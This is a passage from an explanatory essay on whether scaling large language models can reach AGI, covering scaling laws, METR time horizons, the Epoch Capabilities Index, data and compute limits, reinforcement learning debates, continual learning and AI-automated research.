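A run of victories doesn't tell anyone how much compute the next one will cost. Scaling laws are an attempt to say. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's loss, the error in predicting the next token, falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and compute. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted what people now call the Chinchilla law, after the model they built with it:

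L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and L the loss. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) later reconstructed the data from a figure in the paper and fitted the law again in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*. They noticed that Hoffmann's team had reported margins of error so narrow that they would have needed more than 600,000 training runs, when the team had probably done fewer than 500. Their corrected constants differ mainly in the data term:

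| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With the original constants, its parameter term is about 0.083 and its data term about 0.163, which gives a loss of 1.94. Since 10^−0.34 is about 0.46, ten times the parameters would shrink the parameter term to 46 per cent of its value, or 0.038. The loss would fall only to 1.89, because the data term stays the same. Using ten times the data as well would bring the loss down to 1.81. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two steps together require a hundred times as much compute, and they halve the part of the loss that scaling can remove. With the corrected constants, they cut that part to 44 per cent of its value, though it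 is smaller to begin with.

Under this law, therefore, steady gains require steeply rising resources. The law has also been useful in practice. Hoffmann's team worked out that developers should increase data and parameters together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. As a result, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a DeepMind model with four times as many parameters, using the same amount of compute.

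Being able to predict a model's loss is not enough to predict its abilities. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them are punctuation, stock phrases and the ends of common words. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the proof 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it completes the proof 82 per cent of the time. So few tokens decide those steps that the improvement may hardly show in the average loss, even though the model would seem to a user to have suddenly learned to prove things.

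Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this to defend predictability in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They showed that many sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the same models improve smoothly when researchers give partial credit. According to its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI had some success forecasting the model's pass rate on a set of coding problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Such forecasts work when small models already succeed sometimes. Nobody has a formula that converts a loss of 1.81 into the chance of completing a month of original research, and no loss value corresponds to AGI.

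### Time horizons

Researchers therefore measure abilities directly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes half the time. To find it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes an average of their successful times. It then runs the model about six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve has this form:

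p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, p is one half. The number β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, p is 80 per cent when t is a quarter of h.

Supporters of scaling consider the growth of this horizon the strongest trend there is. The first measurements gave a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and a doubling time of seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth since 2024. According to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the horizon at 80 per cent reliability grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. If that continued, a 16-hour horizon would grow to about 1,000 hours,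 or half a working year, in two years.

But METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using when it added Mythos Preview in May 2026. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the range of the original tasks as one second to 16 hours. When a model succeeds at nearly all of them, its curve falls to 50 per cent at or beyond the edge of the data, so a few long tasks or a slightly different curve can move the estimate by many hours. METR (2026) reported that its larger task set of January 2026 mostly left estimates for older models within their previous margins of error. But newer models soon reached the upper end of that set too.

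On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The researchers also write in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. It also reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful.

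The time humans need for a task is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models of late 2024, so some of the apparent speed-up in that period may come from the scale itself. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumed, so the measured gains since then are more trustworthy.

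A more practical objection is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work, because they come with full instructions and automatic scoring. The human times also come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who knows it. Naam compares the horizons with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. He puts the real horizon for 80 per cent success at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for flawed tasks, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times too long.

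OpenAI's own figures partly counter Naam's argument. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough fit of METR's curve to those four numbers gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The same fit gives an 80 per cent horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. So the agents became much better at long tasks but still failed a persistent share of short ones, perhaps because they lacked context or misunderstood the request. Naam is right that benchmarks greatly overstate performance at work, but the case for slow progress is weaker and depends on how much reliability one demands.

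### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons mostly concern software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader, since Epoch AI calculates it from more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores per model. Epoch statistically estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using models that were tested on several of the same benchmarks. This lets it compare a 2023 model with a 2026 one even if the newer model gets nearly full marks on every benchmark used to test the older one. The scale is arbitrary. According to Globaia, a site that plots the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and old scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds data.

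Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. In a later analysis, it put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and 6 points a year for models without long reasoning. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026. That is 16 points higher than GPT-5 about 13 months earlier, so progress had not slowed by then.

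By Naam's rule of thumb, a five-point rise in the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. At fourteen points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, in line with METR's recent trend. Both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks.

A single score can also hide uneven abilities. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where a rival model beat it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Scores can therefore keep rising by 14 points a year without anyone knowing how many points separate the models from AGI.

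The split between 14 and 6 points also matters for the scaling view because larger pretraining runs brought progress slowly, while the faster trend came from adding reinforcement learning and long reasoning. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, scored 138 without long reasoning, while the earlier o1 scored 143 with it. A sceptic can fairly ask whether the faster trend would continue without another such addition. Supporters reply that reinforcement learning and long reasoning can be scaled like anything else. AI may also be speeding up progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR found development at Anthropic very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, although Anthropic redacted the key evidence.

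### Whether the inputs can keep growing

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) asked how long the compute behind the largest training runs could keep growing at its recent rate of about fourfold a year. At that rate, a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's, would come around 2030. They examined power, chips, data and the delays that arise when millions of chips exchange results, and concluded that such a run would probably be feasible.

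Power and chips looked like the tightest limits. A follow-up by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The upper figure is close to the average demand of New York State. Few places could supply that much power to a single site, but developers can split a run between distant data centres if the links between them are fast enough. Advanced packaging and high-speed memory limit chip production more than making the basic silicon does, and manufacturers can expand both given a few years and firm orders.

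Text is harder to expand. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, allowing for quality and repeated use in training, and projected that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need a model of about 41 trillion parameters and about 820 trillion tokens of text, more than twice the stock.

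Developers can add images and video, or train on synthetic data, which models generate themselves. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed that when each generation of a model learned mainly from the output of the last, rare events disappeared first and the text eventually degenerated. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) responded that the damage stays limited if developers add synthetic data to the human data instead of replacing it. Checking the synthetic data helps even more. If a developer generates a thousand solutions to a problem and keeps only the correct ones, the checker adds information that the model did not reliably have. Answers in history or management are much harder to check.

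Price, Alkire and Ahmadi (2025), in the RAND study *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, expect small, specialised systems to dominate if extra data runs out or if algorithms cannot learn much from synthetic data. They expect ever-larger models to remain important only if developers have both plentiful data and algorithms that use it efficiently.

Money may become the limit before electricity does. If the four largest American spenders kept increasing their investment at the latest rate of 84 per cent a year, it would rise from about $730 billion in 2026 to over $8 trillion in 2030, more than a quarter of the present US economy. Unless AI earned enormous revenues by then, the growth would have to slow. In *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?*, Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025) record a disagreement over whether private investors could cover such costs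 or governments would have to organise the funding.

Slower spending would not stop progress, because algorithms and chips also improve. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in training compute, that makes effective compute grow about elevenfold a year. If budgets stayed flat and chips gave a third more calculation per dollar each year, effective compute would still grow almost fourfold a year. Measured in powers of ten, as in Aschenbrenner's sum, that is a little over half the present rate. The estimate is somewhat generous, since researchers also need growing amounts of compute to find better algorithms. If scaling can lead to AGI, slower spending would, by this estimate, delay it by years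 but not prevent it.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. If this training is yielding smaller and smaller gains, recent trends are a poor guide to future progress.

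Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the cost of scaling up reinforcement learning will soon become prohibitive. In pretraining, a model learns from every token of human text. In reinforcement learning, it may produce 10,000 tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. If 8 attempts in 64 succeed, each result provides about half a bit, while the same amount of pretraining text can provide more than 20,000. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord used OpenAI's published charts to show that an improvement that took 100 times as much reasoning when the model was used took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He estimated that matching the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Labs could afford the first such increase because they had started with almost no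 reinforcement learning. But by 2025, xAI's Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and another millionfold increase from there would multiply the total cost of training by about 500,000.

One answer is that some bits of information are more useful than others. Most of the information in web text is trivia, whereas a verdict on a proof bears directly on the skill that developers want. Training recipes also matter. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues (2025) compared recipes using more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They found that performance followed an S-shaped curve, which they could predict from the early part of a run. This supports both sides, because better recipes raised the ceiling and sped up improvement, but every recipe still had a ceiling. The index kept rising at its usual rate for at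 least eleven months after Ord's essay, so progress did not hit a wall immediately. But his argument applies once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a lab's compute, and most labs do not publish that share.

The other dispute is about what the money buys. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with dozens or hundreds, the original models caught up and solved more problems overall.

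Suppose, for example, that a pretrained model solves one problem in 10 per cent of attempts and a harder one in 1 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5.5 to 45 per cent. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve the first and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the second, while the trained model will solve only the first. Yue's team concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, and that it can narrow the range of problems the model is able to solve.

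In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) objected to the measure. The answers in one popular mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time. When they counted only attempts in which the reasoning was also correct, the trained models stayed ahead however many attempts they allowed.

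Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) suspected that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. In *ProRL* they trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original model failed however often they sampled it. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest and small where it was already good. This explains some of the disagreement with Yue's team, who had tested mostly familiar mathematics and code.

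*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) comes closest to settling whether reinforcement learning can create new ability, because it used artificial reasoning problems and controlled everything the model had seen. Reinforcement learning created new ability when pretraining had supplied the basic pieces and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Problems that were too easy only made the model more reliable. This supports the scaling view in programming and mathematics, where developers can produce harder checkable problems almost without limit. They have no comparable supply of practice problems for work where nobody can easily check the answer, or where it takes years to learn whether a decision was right, and more compute does not provide one.

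## The view that a few inventions are missing and the leading labs will find them

Some of the people who did most to build the current approach agree that scaling works but doubt that it will produce AGI without a few more inventions. They mostly name the same gaps. Models stop learning when developers release them, they need far more data than people do, and they lose track of long projects. These researchers expect the missing pieces to work with large pretrained models, so they see no need to start again.

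### Hassabis, Sutskever, Karpathy and Patel

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, is the most optimistic of the four. In January 2026 he told Alex Kantrowitz, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026), that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs. His candidates were continual learning, better memory, long-term planning and more efficient use of the context window, the text a model can take in at once. He was sure that large pretrained models would be a key component of AGI, but not that they would be the only one. In a podcast that Transformer quotes, he put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50 per cent.

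Hassabis has changed his forecast for AGI much more than his list of missing inventions. In January he expected AGI in five to ten years, and by about the end of May he expected it around 2030, give or take a year. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the two statements in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026) and sided with the earlier one. In October Hassabis shortened the estimate again, to two to three years, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026). Yet in April he still described continual learning and memory as unsolved. He seems to have become more confident that somebody will fill the gaps soon, partly because of progress in agents. He has also admitted that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments pay attention, so the latest date may be partly advocacy.

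Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a co-author of its GPT-3 paper, was once among the strongest believers in scale. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people, passing hard tests and then failing at simple related tasks. He expected the current approach to earn a great deal of money but eventually stall, and estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was five to twenty years away. Sutskever agrees that ideas are missing, but not that the leading labs will find them. He left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) to look for them himself.

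Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, and was scathing about the code that agents wrote. In January 2026 he reported that agents wrote about 80 per cent of his code, up from 20 per cent two months earlier. In May he joined Anthropic's pretraining team to help start a group that uses the company's model, Claude, to speed up pretraining research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He had clearly changed his mind about coding agents, but it is less clear whether he has dropped the ten-year estimate, since a person can think AGI is a decade away and still want to work on it.

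Patel thinks continual learning is the main obstacle. In a June 2025 essay he compared using an LLM to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. In December 2025 he predicted that the labs would soon release something they called continual learning and that it would be real progress, but that matching how well a person learns on the job might take another five to ten years. He expects a long series of improvements rather than the one or two big ideas Hassabis talks about.

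### Why new learning damages old skills

A company that has trained a model on trillions of tokens cannot simply keep training it, because the same weights serve many skills. For example, a model might have only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Training on an old example, with inputs (1, 1) and a correct answer of 2, has left both weights at 1. A new example has inputs (1, 0) and a correct answer of 3. Since the second input is zero, the training program changes only w₁, raising it to 3. The model now gets the new example right but answers the old one with 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have fitted both, but training did not find them because the old example was no longer in the data.

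The same thing happens in a network with billions of weights. If the old training had reached a low point of the old loss, a change Δ in the weights raises that loss by about

½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H records how steeply the old loss rises in each direction. New data determines Δ, but training on it alone takes no account of H. Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting.

One remedy is to mix old data into every update, which in the small example would lead the program to 3 and −1. This works, and developers do something like it when they train a new version of a model, but it takes far too much computation to repeat each time one of many millions of users explains something. Another remedy, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind used in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017), is to estimate which weights matter most to the old skills and penalise changes to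 them. But the more weights the method protects, the less room the network has to learn anything new.

Long training can also make a network worse at learning. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues gave a network a series of 2,000 image-sorting tasks. It scored 89 per cent on an early task and 77 per cent on the last, no better than a network with a single layer. They prevented most of this decline by continually resetting a few little-used units to random values, a method they call continual backpropagation. Sutton now runs a start-up, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the method. The 2024 experiments don't fully support that claim, because they mainly tested whether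 networks could still learn new tasks, and they used networks far smaller than an LLM.

### Three substitutes for learning on the job

The simplest substitute is to leave the weights alone and put everything into the context window. Models are good at using information in their context, but storing it takes a lot of memory. Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, stores about 330 kilobytes of intermediate results for every token in its context. Someone who hears or reads 150 words a minute for eight hours a day takes in about 12 million tokens in six months of work, so storing one employee's experience would take about 4 terabytes. The model's weights, by comparison, hold less than a tenth of a bit for each token of its training data, which is why its recall of that data is hazy. Models also become less reliable as the input grows, even on very simple tasks, as the database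 company Chroma found when it tested 18 of them for *Context Rot* (2025).

A second substitute is the harness's file of notes. Keeping notes takes few resources, and people can read and correct them, but a person or a program has to decide what to keep. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes a model that kept rewriting its own notes. With 18,282 tokens of notes, the model scored 66.7 per cent. In the next rewrite it cut them to 122 tokens, and its score fell to 57.1 per cent, lower than without notes. The researchers got better results by having the model add and edit separate entries instead of rewriting the whole file. But much of what people learn at work can't be put into words, so even good notes would miss it.

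The third option is to change the weights after all, but more carefully. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin and colleagues at Meta, 2025) gave a model a large bank of memory slots and updated only those that the new facts used unusually heavily. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts cut the model's score on older questions by 89 per cent. The new method taught it just as much but cut the score by 11 per cent. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon and colleagues, 2025) kept training a model on the text it was reading. With 128,000 tokens of context, the model predicted text as well as a standard transformer and ran 2.7 times as fast, but it was much worse at finding a single detail buried in the text. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld and colleagues, January 2026) used a model with a worked example in its context to teach the same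 model without the example. The model learned several skills in a row with little forgetting.

These results make continual learning look like a problem that ordinary research can solve, which favours Hassabis and Patel over anyone who thinks it impossible for neural networks. But the experiments involved a handful of skills or a limited stock of facts, and none came close to six months of learning in a job. Some of the remaining problems are practical. A model that changes after release is no longer the one its developer tested for safety, and a company would have to store separate changes for each customer. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (August 2026) reported unconfirmed rumours about a model from Sutskever's company that updates its weights during use.

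### Sample efficiency

A child of 13 has heard at most about 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many. Driving gives a similar ratio. A writer in Transformer needed 50 hours of supervised driving, perhaps 1,500 miles, before she could take her test. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation.

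Both comparisons exaggerate the gap. Waymo drove many of those miles after its cars were already competent, and the company must show that they can handle accidents too rare for a learner to encounter. The teenager already had 16 years of experience seeing and moving. The BabyLM competition asks researchers to train language models on no more than a child's 100 million words. In 2023 the winning models did better on its language tests than models trained on trillions of words. Much of the extra text therefore seems to give models a breadth of knowledge that no 13-year-old has, from organic chemistry to Portuguese case law.

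The remaining disagreement is about evolution. If evolution built a great deal of knowledge into the human brain, then pretraining is the machine's equivalent, and counting its data against the model is unfair. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which are hundreds of millions of years old. But he points out that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and robustly, and evolution cannot have prepared them for either. He concludes that people have a better general method of learning. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist interviewed by Transformer, is less sure. He suggests that people may only be better at learning "the things that are relevant in the human world". People designed programming for people, so it may suit human minds more than Sutskever allows.

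Pretrained models can also learn quickly within a conversation. In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2026), Edward Chang of Stanford gave leading models two examples in which a minus sign meant addition, such as "7 − 4 = 11". All of them then answered 11 to "8 − 3". Chang compares this with a four-year-old who can recognise cats after seeing three or four labelled photographs, because she has already spent four years looking at things. But what the models learn this way is lost when the conversation ends, and making it permanent usually takes many more examples. Sample efficiency and continual learning are therefore partly the same problem.

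How much this gap matters depends on the supply of data. A developer can train one model on a million cases and sell copies of it, while each human trainee must start from scratch. Where cases are plentiful, the model may therefore still be cheaper than training people, even if it learns slowly. It is poorly suited to an unusual business or to any situation that has rarely come up before.

### Long projects, and a proposed coordination layer

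In February 2026, Hassabis said that current systems plan well over short periods but not over long ones (Sharma, *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*). Long-term planning is difficult partly because there are so many possible plans. A project with ten options at each of 30 steps has 10³⁰ of them. Someone who can divide the project into five stages of six steps, and plan each stage separately, has to consider only five million. The hard part is finding a good division, especially for a project unlike any in the training data.

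Learning to plan is difficult too, because reinforcement learning needs outcomes. A new product may take a year to succeed or fail, and it is hard to tell from the result which of a thousand decisions caused it. Sutskever thinks it would help to have a better value function, which is a learned estimate of how well things are going partway through. A chess player who loses her queen for nothing knows she has blundered before the game ends. Game-playing programs have had good value functions for years, but training one for a research project is much harder, because a week of failures may be useful progress.

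Chang thinks the labs are looking for the missing piece in the wrong place. He treats the LLM as a store of patterns, which he considers necessary for AGI, and proposes a separate layer of software to control it. This coordination layer would bring out the patterns relevant to a task, check whether the model's reasoning supports its answer, keep a record of decisions so that the system can go back on them, and decide when several agents have agreed or should decline to answer. He models the first of these jobs with a score:

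S = ρ_d − d_r − γ log k

Here ρ_d is how strongly the examples and instructions support a given rule, d_r is how unstable the model's answers are when the wording changes, k is the number of examples, and γ sets the penalty for adding more. The model follows the rule with the highest score. Two examples were enough to make the model treat minus as addition, but in theory too many examples could lower that rule's score. Chang calls this a description that can't yet be used to make exact predictions.

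Chang's evidence is suggestive but thin. He gave models mathematics problems with a false hint and counted how often they accepted it. GPT-3.5 never did, GPT-4o did in 4.2 per cent of cases and GPT-5.1 in 11.4 per cent, apparently because a stronger model can produce a more plausible justification. With the coordination layer, GPT-5.1's rate fell to zero, and it still accepted 88 per cent of valid hints. However, the set had only 100 problems, so even zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 per cent. Chang also devised both the remedy and the explanation of why it works.

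Chang makes a prediction that could prove him wrong. On a set of questions about cause and effect, the leading models he tested scored at least 96 per cent when asked about what they could observe. When asked what would have happened if something had been different, GPT-4 Turbo scored 75 per cent and the later GPT-5.2 only 20 per cent. Chang predicts that scaling or reinforcement learning alone will not bring any model's score on the second kind of question within ten points of its score on the first. Two models are too few to show a trend, and both are now old, so the test is worth repeating on current ones.

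The labs already have much of this software in the harnesses around their models, which store notes, run checks and retry failed steps. Chang's more distinctive claim is that memory belongs in the software and not in the weights. If he is right, continual learning is mostly an engineering problem, and the companies with the best harnesses have a head start. Patel's example of the saxophone student suggests that Chang is wrong, because she could not learn to play from any set of written notes.

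### Whether the leading labs would find the missing pieces

The labs can afford to try many ideas at once and to test what they find at full scale. They also hire people to look beyond the present design. According to the publication Transformer, OpenAI recently recruited Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer architecture, to study new architectures.

Talent is also leaving the leading labs. In two years, researchers founded 29 independent laboratories that together raised $23 billion, according to figures from The Economist in Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* SSI alone has raised about $8 billion. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that Hassabis has also stepped back from running DeepMind, becoming its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist in August.

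The leading labs are more likely to end up with the missing inventions than to make them, because they can also use discoveries made elsewhere. Researchers at Google invented the transformer and published it in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Papers and job changes spread most ideas among the labs within months. A newcomer could stay ahead only if it kept its method secret and could also afford to scale it up. SSI has come closer to this than most: it has told the public little about its methods, and in July it got access to Nvidia's newest hardware, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

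### AI systems that do AI research

The labs' other advantage may be their own models, which now do part of the research. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" while people supervise. The company put the share at under 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings. The figures also measure Claude's share of the work, which can be very different from its share of the progress. If Claude leads the quarter of the projects that are easiest to specify, people may still be doing nearly all the work that determines whether the next model is better.

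In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. This claim, too, rests on the company's own measurements. OpenAI reported that more than half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In October the agents succeeded at 35 per cent of such tasks. If more than half of those successes also needed intervention, the agents completed fewer than one in five of the tasks without help. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

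Outsiders have tested much less, but their results are useful because the labs did not assess their own models. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both resulting studies. Repeating one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result. Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers may judge a machine's attempt at their own project harshly. Still, the result agrees with METR's finding that models are weaker at judgement than at coding.

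Partial automation could still lead to rapid progress if each improvement in AI sped up the research behind the next one enough. Suppose that a 10 per cent improvement in the models speeds up research enough to produce a further 6 per cent, which in turn produces 3.6 per cent, and so on. The improvements would add up to 25 per cent. If the first 10 per cent instead produced a further 11 per cent, each round would be larger than the last, and the process would sustain itself until something such as a shortage of chips stopped it. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that these feedback loops are not yet self-sustaining. AI can therefore make research faster, perhaps much faster, while people and compute still limit its speed.

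### Whether current AI could invent its successor

Some sceptics think AI will be no help with the part that matters most. Sarma and colleagues describe their position: current systems may lack what AGI requires and also be unable to invent the design that would supply it, in which case people must make the breakthrough. The argument has three steps:

1. Current systems lack some capacity that AGI needs.
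2. To invent a design with that capacity, an inventor must already have it.
3. Therefore current systems cannot invent the design, and people will have to.

The conclusion that they cannot do it follows from the first two steps, but the second is false as a general rule. Engineers who could not fly built aeroplanes, and DeepMind's programmers built a Go program that could beat any of them. A model that forgets every conversation could, in principle, work out a learning rule for a model that doesn't. Forgetting would hamper it during a long project, but saved notes would partly make up for that. Marblestone also argues in Transformer that scaling need not solve continual learning directly, because a scaled-up model might work as a researcher and invent the solution. He doubts that this will happen soon, because he thinks leaving the present paradigm will be too hard for LLMs.

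The second step is much more plausible if the missing capacity is originality itself, because a system that could not form new concepts could not invent anything that needed one. But the next design may not need a new concept. The transformer arguably did not. Other researchers had published attention three years earlier, and the transformer's inventors mainly showed that a network could use it without recurrence. Software can search for that kind of improvement. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, in which LLMs propose changes to programs and an automatic test keeps the best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had known since 1969.

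Sarma and colleagues claim, more carefully than most, that current systems cannot "reliably" produce conceptual leaps. But a researcher who can run thousands of attempts may not need reliability. If one proposal in a thousand is a real breakthrough, 10,000 proposals will contain about ten. The hard part is recognising them. If a quick test passes every good idea and wrongly passes 1 per cent of the bad ones, the lab is left with about 110 candidates, of which 100 are worthless, and telling them apart may require expensive training runs. AlphaEvolve avoided this problem because a computer can check a matrix multiplication almost instantly, but there is no comparably fast way to check whether a model will still be learning well after six months in a job.

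The argument therefore fails as a proof, but it leaves a reasonable doubt about whether AI systems can judge which of their ideas are good. Kirgis's study somewhat supports that doubt. The doubt matters less for a lab where people choose the ideas and thousands of agents build and test them, which is roughly how Anthropic and OpenAI describe their work today.

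## The view that machines must learn from the world rather than from text

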